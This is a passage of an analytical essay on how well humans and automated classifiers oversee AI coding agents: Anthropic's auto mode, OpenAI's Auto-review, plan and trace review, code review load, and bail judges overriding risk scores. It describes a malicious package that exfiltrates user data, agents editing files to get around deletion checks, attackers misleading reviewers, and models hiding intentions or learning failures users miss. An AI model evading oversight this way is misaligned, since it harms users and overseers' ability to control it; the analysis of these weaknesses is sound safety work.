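One reason the addition is so small is that the errors weren't independent. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5.2% of the 116 that it missed. If the errors were independent, the chance of a result that low would be less than 1%, counting each session as a separate trial. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, one or two of them might account for most of the classifier's misses, and the pattern would be weaker evidence about commands in general.

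The other, more important reason is that people caught very few dangerous commands of any kind. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the two checks together would have stopped about 953 commands, only 10 more than they did. A reviewer who caught half of the dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, would have raised the total to about 995, or 94.5%. Independent errors are therefore useful only if the reviewer is already reasonably good.

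Each of those six catches would take a lot of reading in ordinary work. If one command in a thousand were dangerous (an invented figure) and people did as well as they did in the study, they would catch one dangerous command that the classifier missed for roughly every 175,000 prompts. At five seconds a prompt, that is about 240 hours of reading, plus whatever time the agent spends waiting.

Anthropic emphasises that testers got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through prompts faster from the start. Still, 5% is close to the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code users reject. The two groups were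 doing different work, but testers late in a session seem to have hardly distinguished dangerous commands from ordinary ones.

Fatigue within the session explains surprisingly few of the misses, though. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, people would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, or 36 of the 910 they let through. Most testers would still have approved the dangerous command. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", not understood the command, or not cared what happened to files that weren't theirs. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but this study gives no reason to expect that it would make them good reviewers.

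The last of those explanations seriously limits the result. A developer working on her own database knows what is in it and has more to lose than a paid tester. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The company that sells the classifier also designed and reported the study, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, which should be the easiest for a classifier to detect.

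The study also gives no false alarm rate for the testers. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would block about as many dangerous commands as they did, while holding up a lot of useful work. Without that rate, nobody can use the study to calculate the value of review. Even a false alarm rate of zero probably wouldn't make the human reviewers look effective, since they would still have missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

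### Commands that look harmless

Human and automated reviewers can both miss a harmful command when its text gives little sign of harm. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, gives the example of a package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The tool that fetches them is malicious and sends out the user's data. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. A person asked to approve the command would probably allow it too, because it looks like ordinary setup.

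Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past it. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Those claims rest on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which made ten attempts at each of 72 prompt injection scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three recent Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models even with permission checks switched off. The test therefore suggests that the models resist prompt injection well, but it can't show much about the classifier, because almost none of the attacks would have succeeded without it.

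### Danger and permission

Classifiers seem less reliable when they have to judge what the user allowed. Anthropic drew its 52 cases of overreach from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Some of the 52 actions were judged to have gone too far because a person had said no. In those cases the human reviewer caught the problem, and the classifier was graded against that person's decision. People wouldn't necessarily have caught all 52, and the set can't provide a human miss rate because it excludes overreach that nobody noticed. But it does show real users stopping actions they didn't want, which the August experiment couldn't show because its commands were bad whoever was asking.

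In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had been running Claude Code with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who had been carefully approving every action. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it measured how typical testers click, not how well a careful developer reviews her own work. When the company argued in August that auto mode was safer for most users, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

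Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding independent test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, reach or risk of the action was not. "Clean up the old test data" would be such a request if several teams kept test data in the same place. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with a known right answer.

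Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that it should have stopped. Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows automatically. An agent that lacked the usual command for deleting something would often edit a file to the same effect. But of the 160 actions it did evaluate, the classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

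Ji and colleagues made the tasks deliberately ambiguous, so 81% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use. They also tested a version from the spring that Anthropic has since changed. Still, the classifier missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, and when permission was unclear, it missed most of the commands it should have blocked and also raised many false alarms. Moving the blocking threshold would reduce one of those errors only by increasing the other.

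No study seems to have tested people on the same ambiguous tasks, though that comparison would bear most on whether human review differs in kind. The user who typed the request may know which test data she meant, which the classifier does not. A prompt naming the exact target might lead her to use that knowledge. If the prompt shows a wildcard pattern in a long command, she may well approve it and find out afterwards what it affected. In either case, the program could ask her which data she meant.

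### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in actual use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

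This evidence comes from real work rather than the artificial setting of the tester study. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and exactly 10 in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the rate at which it flagged sessions in each mode, and either mode's rate could be higher.

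Users also choose their mode, and some follow Anthropic's advice in doing so. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more production-level accidents because they contain more production-level work. A fair comparison would need sessions with similar tasks, or users assigned to a mode at random. The result makes it harder to believe that manual prompts offer strong protection, but it doesn't establish how much safer auto mode is.

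The gain in speed is easier to accept. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, although developers who adopt auto mode early might have submitted more anyway.

### OpenAI's sandbox and its reviewer

OpenAI has made a similar replacement in Codex, but most commands there need no approval. Codex runs inside a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. The agent needs approval only to do something outside those limits. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent answers these approval requests instead of the user, while the sandbox's limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

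Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Across the company's use, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than they would with manual approval.

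In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running hostile code or sending data out, and about 90% when the set also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The company attributes most of those additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block. It publishes no comparison with human reviewers on the same cases. In the Trajectory Labs test, Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks against an OpenAI model from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

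OpenAI checked that the reviewer wasn't too strict by giving it requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. But Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review was built partly because users can approve requests without fully understanding them. If some of those users approved something harmful, the test would count the reviewer as correct for agreeing with them. A better test would use verdicts from people who had time to examine each request, though these are expensive to collect.

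OpenAI also warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security, since attackers in OpenAI's tests misled it into approving commands. It does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions either, because such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. A human reviewer who saw only the same request would have much the same weakness.

### The approvals that remain

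Auto mode has moved most of the user's authority from the approval prompt to the conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository until she lifts the restriction. She can also clear a block by naming the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, a force-push overwrites a shared line of development, so writing "you can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't name the branch. Her permission normally covers only that one action. This is more deliberate than clicking a button, since she has to know what she is allowing in order to write it down.

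The classifier finds these instructions by rereading the conversation, so a restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session and drops the message that contained it. A deny rule still applies after the session is shortened.

The developers Vorwerck interviewed had kept some approvals for themselves. Kai Zhou, of the autonomous driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's work for him, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, of the healthcare company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages because he doesn't like Claude acting for him when he communicates with another person. A better classifier might write or screen those messages well without meeting his objection, which is about who is speaking. Kunsman checks production work by hand partly because of errors, which a better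 program could reduce, and partly because he remains responsible for what happens.

Claude Code still sends a few deletions to a person for approval. If a command would remove the user's home directory, for instance, an auto mode session in a terminal normally shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software denies the command and gives the agent alternative instructions. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately. A developer who is away from her desk loses no files because the default is to refuse, and she needs to respond only if she wants the deletion to go ahead.

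Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps at the end of October 2026, so the same question now arises for people who don't write software. The August figures came only from Claude Code and may not hold for an agent that handles someone's email. In November the company introduced Claude Ship, which can approve routine code changes under a policy the team writes and pass riskier ones to a person, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

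Claude Duet, an agent that works through a user's connected accounts while they are away, keeps more of the approval prompts. It asks before making payments, deleting information or sending potentially sensitive messages, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). Each request shows the action, its destination and its content, and a separate automated check assesses whether the action matches what the user wanted. Every payment needs new approval, and Duet is not allowed to move money between bank accounts even if the user approves. Anthropic acknowledges that too many requests would lead people to tap through them, and plans to keep adjusting how often Duet asks.

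## Reviewing an agent's plans and finished work

People can also review an agent's work in larger pieces, by reading its plan before it starts (*plan review*) or its results after it finishes. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions, and Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users examine plans more closely. If that is right, human judgement may change what an agent does mainly at the planning stage.

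### Why users reject more plans than commands

The gap could arise even if users read plans no more carefully than commands, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one decision, and a plan contains 16 decisions that she judges independently. She will reject $1 - 0.97^{16}$, or about 39%, of plans. The decisions in a real plan depend on one another, so this estimate is rough, but the gap alone is weak evidence that users read plans more closely.

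Plans may also be worse than commands. The agent writes a plan when it has the least information about the task, whereas many of its later commands follow from a direction the user has already accepted. Developers probably ask for plans mainly when a task is large or unclear, which would raise the rejection rate even if they reviewed plans no more carefully than commands.

Another explanation is that a plan shows how the agent understands the goal. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey intervened much more often because an agent had misunderstood the task than because it was about to run something risky. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a study in which 7 of 12 people added their own preferences while an agent was planning. Users know things about their goals that the agent doesn't, so one would expect them to correct it most often at the planning stage.

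The smaller number of plans probably matters less. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so seeing fewer requests is unlikely to raise the rejection rate from 3% to 39% by itself.

Plans are easier to read than shell commands, which probably helps users object to them. But a readable plan can also mislead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The developer who lost his live files would probably have approved a plan to delete an old test copy, because the plan wouldn't have mentioned the pointers inside the copy.

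The goal explanation and the number of decisions in each plan seem to me the most plausible explanations, but the published figures aren't enough to tell the explanations apart. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for the 39%, and doesn't say whether asking for a small change counts as a rejection. It would help to know how the rate varies with plan length and with the number of plans a user has already seen.

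A rejection doesn't show that the user was right. A rejected plan usually isn't run, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked, and a user who rejected 39% of plans at random would produce the same figure. A user who objects because she wants to keep the old page layout is right almost by definition, but one who objects because she thinks a software library can't do what the plan requires may be mistaken, and the agent may then replace a good plan with a worse one. Researchers could measure how often this happens by running the rejected and revised plans on copies of the project and asking people to compare the results without telling them which is which.

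A second model could make some of these objections faster. For example, it could look up what the library does or notice that a plan leaves out part of the request. But it couldn't look up a preference the user has never expressed. When she rejects a plan because of such a preference, she tells the agent something it didn't know, though the agent could often have learned it by asking her before writing the plan.

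### What people miss in finished work

The three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested whether people can find an agent's mistakes by reading a *trace*, the record of its steps. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool for supervising an agent that browses the web. Its trace includes the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

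In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The mistakes were small but changed the answer. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of those participants noticed, but none of the three worked out the correct answer. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

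The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task, which the researchers prepared by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps.
- A text with links to evidence explained how the agent had reached its answer.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made.

Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task against about six and a half for each of the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a badly executed one.

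For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
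| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and average confidence scores that the researchers report. They show that the new display didn't help participants catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants would otherwise have rejected. Participants who missed an error became more confident that they were right.

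All of these effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time saved on recognised errors includes zero. Even the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

The increase in confidence is easy to understand, though, because the display put a green tick beside each requirement reported as complete. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so participants also saw a tick when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A summary that copies the agent's errors can't provide an independent check on them.

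The agent also lacked some information that the user had. It assumed that the family buying aquarium passes didn't live in Washington state, and only two participants noticed this assumption, although residency affects the price. A better program could find the youth price, but it might have to ask where the family lived. The user could answer that question in a few seconds, but would have to suspect the assumption was there to find it in a long trace.

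### Code review at twice the output

Experienced developers routinely review finished work, and AI has greatly increased the amount they have to review. A *pull request* is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can examine before the author merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

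The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of developers submitting them also rose, so the total grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around 50%. Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, people still reviewed more of them than before. But the typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved most of the additional ones without comment.

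The merge rate and the rate of *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, stayed roughly flat. The merge rate measures how many changes pass review, not how carefully anyone reads them, so a steady merge rate doesn't show that the missing human reviews had added only delay. If every reviewer approved everything unread, the rate would be very high. It also fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers could have rejected more, or developers could have abandoned more of what their agents produced.

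Reverts are better evidence because they follow from problems that someone found after merging. If review had once stopped many obvious faults and then become useless, reverts should have risen. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

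Reviewers could become much less thorough without changing the revert rate much. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious defect, reviewers catch half of those, and developers later revert a quarter of the ones that get through. Developers then revert 0.25% of all changes because of missed defects. If reviewers stop catching anything, that figure rises to 0.5%. The increase could easily go unnoticed among reverts made for other reasons, even though twice as many serious defects would reach customers.

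The flat rates could therefore have several explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught much. Authors may have checked their own work more carefully. Some defects may also take years to cause trouble, or make the code harder to change without leading to a revert. The company could distinguish between these explanations by planting known defects in pull requests and comparing how many its human and AI reviewers find.

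AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments. So although reviewers checked all code less thoroughly as the volume grew, they apparently didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in data from 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written jointly by people and AI received no review or comment from anyone else. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four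 of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though they merged faster. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to say and a confused one may ask many questions.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

One response to faulty changes is to add review by more senior people. In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage when shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

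Internal documents supported part of this story. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for a meeting about the outages initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the infrastructure, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" when engineers changed the most critical parts of the site.

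Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon may have planned some extra scrutiny without adopting the rule the newspaper described, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

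If a senior engineer had reviewed the change in the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, she might have known that the wiki was out of date, which the tool apparently didn't account for. That would have helped, but correcting the page would also have helped everyone who used it afterwards. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have. A technical limit on how far one change can spread would contain similar errors whoever made them, including those that a senior reviewer misses.

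Sign-off could still make a senior engineer responsible for the change, which neither a corrected wiki nor a technical limit can do. But she can reasonably answer for the change only if she has time to understand it. If agents double the number of changes and a few senior people must approve them all, they will probably approve many without comment, as the reviewers in He and colleagues' study did.

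### Checking without redoing the work

Anyone who reviews an agent's finished work seems to have to either check everything, which repeats the work and means the agent has saved her little, or check only part and trust the rest. Both happened in the third study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may be one reason the new display made so little difference to accuracy. Participants also tended to check the parts where right and wrong were clear, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

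The dilemma doesn't apply to work that is much easier to verify than to do. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but a reviewer can check the whole answer, 89 × 97, with one multiplication.

Most of what agents do is only partly quick to check. A person can quickly confirm that every recipe on a list is a tuna appetizer, but to confirm that the list is complete she has to search the site again. She can verify the sums in the aquarium task in a minute, but she has to visit the aquarium's website to find out whether the prices are right. Omissions are especially time-consuming to check for, because the result doesn't show what the agent left out.

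Partial checking can also be more than trust if the reviewer checks a random sample. If 10% of the entries in a long list are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one wrong entry about 88% of the time. If only one entry in 1,000 is wrong, that falls to about 2%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent's work is generally poor, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous error, such as a deletion that destroys a database.

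Easy verification adds little to the case for human review, because a program can usually do the checking too. It can multiply two numbers, test whether code runs and compare each price with the one on a website. If a standard is precise enough to make checking easy, the check can often be automated.

Automated tests can leave out much of what matters. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI-written code that passed its tests was often unfit for use. Someone had to judge what "fit for use" required beyond the tests. But a reviewer who finds a missing requirement can often add a test for it.

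A person has the clearest advantage when she can recognise a good result quickly but nobody has written down what makes it good. For example, she can tell in seconds that a letter doesn't sound like her. One participant in the first study received five of the six relevant tuna recipes and decided that was probably good enough. Others changed what they wanted after seeing the results, for example by adding dishes once they had seen the menu. A program that compared their results with their original requests would have checked against goals they no longer had.

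The best argument for plan review is that a user can often tell from a short plan that the agent is solving the wrong problem, while changing direction still takes little work. She usually can't tell whether every step will work, because she would have to do much of the task to find out. So it makes sense to ask her whether the plan describes what she wants, and to use tests and other checks to determine whether it will work.

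### The skill a reviewer needs

Even when checking is worthwhile, people may become worse at it if they stop doing the work themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial automation, made this argument in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. When the system fails, the operator has to take over with little recent practice, often in an unusual situation that demands more skill than the routine work. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Better automation can make the problem worse, because rarer failures give the operator less practice.

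Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing now happens to people who supervise AI agents, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while following its plan, judging its actions and anticipating harm. The agent produces more material than she can read, so she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As she does less of the underlying work, she loses the knowledge she needs to notice when a shortcut fails. A beginner who has always used an agent may never acquire that knowledge.

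Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make the agents worse. If developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The model could also learn which failures users rarely notice. Mitchell and colleagues don't claim to have observed this, but companies do treat approvals as evidence of good judgement, as OpenAI did when it tested its automated reviewer.

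The argument is plausible, but direct evidence that supervising agents erodes skill is limited. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and collected no new data. Much of the research they cite concerns older kinds of automation or people using chatbots. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that they would miss more of an agent's mistakes. Developers also report that supervising agents is dull and leaves them distant from the code, but boredom and inattention don't necessarily mean they have lost skill.

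The stronger measurements of human review don't show a loss of skill either. Testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but expertise doesn't fade in a few hours, and tired people can recover overnight. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study commented on a smaller share of pull requests when their workload doubled, as one would expect even if their skill hadn't changed. To test Bainbridge's argument on agents, researchers would need to test the same developers on planted errors over a year or more, and compare those who handed most of their coding to agents with similar colleagues who kept coding more by hand.

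One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works through a plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These points show that supervising an agent is harder than evaluating search results, but not that people can't learn to do it. The developers who reject 39% of plans may already be learning to focus on the decisions where they can contribute most.

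If Bainbridge's argument holds for agents, it applies to some human contributions much more than others. A developer who no longer writes code may lose the ability to spot subtle defects, and automated reviewers may well become better than her at finding them. But she will still know where she lives and what she wanted the software to do, so she can correct an agent's assumptions about either.

Code review spreads knowledge among developers as well as finding defects, as He and colleagues point out. Merge and revert rates don't measure how well it spreads knowledge. An AI reviewer may find the same defects as a colleague, but it can't understand the code for her. If the company needs someone who can take over when its agents fail, that person has to learn how the code works. She could do that without holding up each change, by studying changes after they merge or writing some of the code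 herself.

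## Judges who override risk scores

A user who rejects an agent's plan rarely finds out whether the rejection was right. There is better evidence about bail judges who override a risk score, because researchers can see whether the people they release stay out of trouble until trial.

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple formulas. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he found, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

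Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but their effect on his plans is obvious. However, people who are free to depart from a formula in such exceptional cases may find exceptions far too often. They may decide that the professor looks tired, or remember another professor who stayed at home, and each mistaken departure loses some of the formula's accuracy.

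### What the score leaves out

Many American states use algorithms to predict whether a defendant will get into trouble before trial, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied one used in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm assigns points for factors such as age, earlier arrests and convictions, pending charges and probation status. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for all others, often with regular check-ins.

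The judge receives a report with the scores, the facts behind them, and details that the algorithm doesn't use. These details include the full description of the charge, the defendant's address, race and gender, and whether he has a telephone. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial agency officer has also noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim or signs of dangerous mental illness.

The judges certainly changed outcomes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

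### Outcomes nobody can observe

It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because crime outcomes exist only for defendants whom a judge released, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that defendant would have committed a crime. Looking at released defendants with the same score doesn't solve the problem, because judges may have detained the more dangerous people with that score. In that case, the released defendants would make the whole group look safer than it is.

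Angelova and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. First, they compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. A judge who releases 90% of defendants may see more misconduct than one who releases 70% simply because she is more lenient. So they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the same share of defendants in order of their scores, starting with the lowest.

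Angelova and colleagues then estimated the missing outcomes, as their second step. Within a given shift, cases reach judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants on average. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, her cases show how that whole group behaves, including people stricter judges would have detained. Where no judge released everyone, they fitted a line to the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

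The conclusions depend heavily on this step. If one allows that the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### How 62 judges compared with the score

The study covered 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the score. On average, the judges' decisions raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average rate. A more cautious estimate, which extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the score. Compared with a more sophisticated algorithm given the same facts, 95% did worse.

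They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. This result is less secure. Random mistakes can make a judge do as badly as a lottery, but to do worse, she has to pick the wrong people systematically. Of the defendants who were released, 15.9% got into trouble, and an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have if everyone had been released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, only about 9% of the detained would have got into trouble if both figures are right. That is possible, but the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the detained may well have been about as risky as the released.

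The remaining 10% of judges did better than the score. This probably wasn't luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half (the correlation was 0.64 after adjusting for noise).

Angelova and colleagues looked for what set better judges apart by comparing those who very probably did worse than the score with everyone else, the better group. The two groups overrode the score about equally often for defendants with similar scores and records. Years on the bench made no clear difference either. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so there was roughly a one in three chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

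The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more willing to release people with an aggravating factor, even though that did predict misconduct. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, whereas the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

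The weaker judges also overreacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they imposed rather than from better prediction. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If treatment keeps a defendant out of trouble, ordering it lowers his risk, however well the judge estimated that risk. A program could also recommend treatment, but this one was not given that option.

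### When useful knowledge isn't enough

Suppose a court sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800 of them. The numbers are invented. The score puts 800 defendants in a low-risk group and 200 in a high-risk group, and the judge knows something important about 20 people in each:

- Of the low-risk defendants, 780 are ordinary cases with a 10% chance of misconduct. The other 20 have recently made threats, and their chance is 60%.
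- Of the high-risk defendants, 180 are ordinary cases with a 30% chance. The other 20 have just started a treatment that works, and their chance is 5%.

If the judge swaps only these two groups of 20, she prevents 11 cases of misconduct. But if she also detains 80 ordinary low-risk defendants because of irrelevant details, and releases 80 ordinary high-risk ones in their place, each of those swaps adds 0.2 cases on average.

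| Who decides | Overrides | Defendants released | Expected cases of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0 | 800 | 90 |
| Judge who acts only on what she knows | 40 | 800 | 79 |
| Judge who also acts on meaningless details | 200 | 800 | 95 |

The second judge has the same knowledge as the first but does worse than the score. She could have made 110 unfounded overrides, or nearly three for each well-founded one, before losing the benefit of what she knew. The emergency doctors whom Alur and colleagues studied also had useful information but did worse than a simple rule.

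Kleinberg and colleagues found evidence of this kind of inconsistency by training an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing defendants according to the predicted decisions gave better results than the judges' real decisions did. The researchers conclude that a key problem is that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. This applies Christiano's proposal to real data, using a prediction of the reviewer's verdict in place of the verdict itself. The prediction did better because it kept the judges' usual policy and dropped their lapses.

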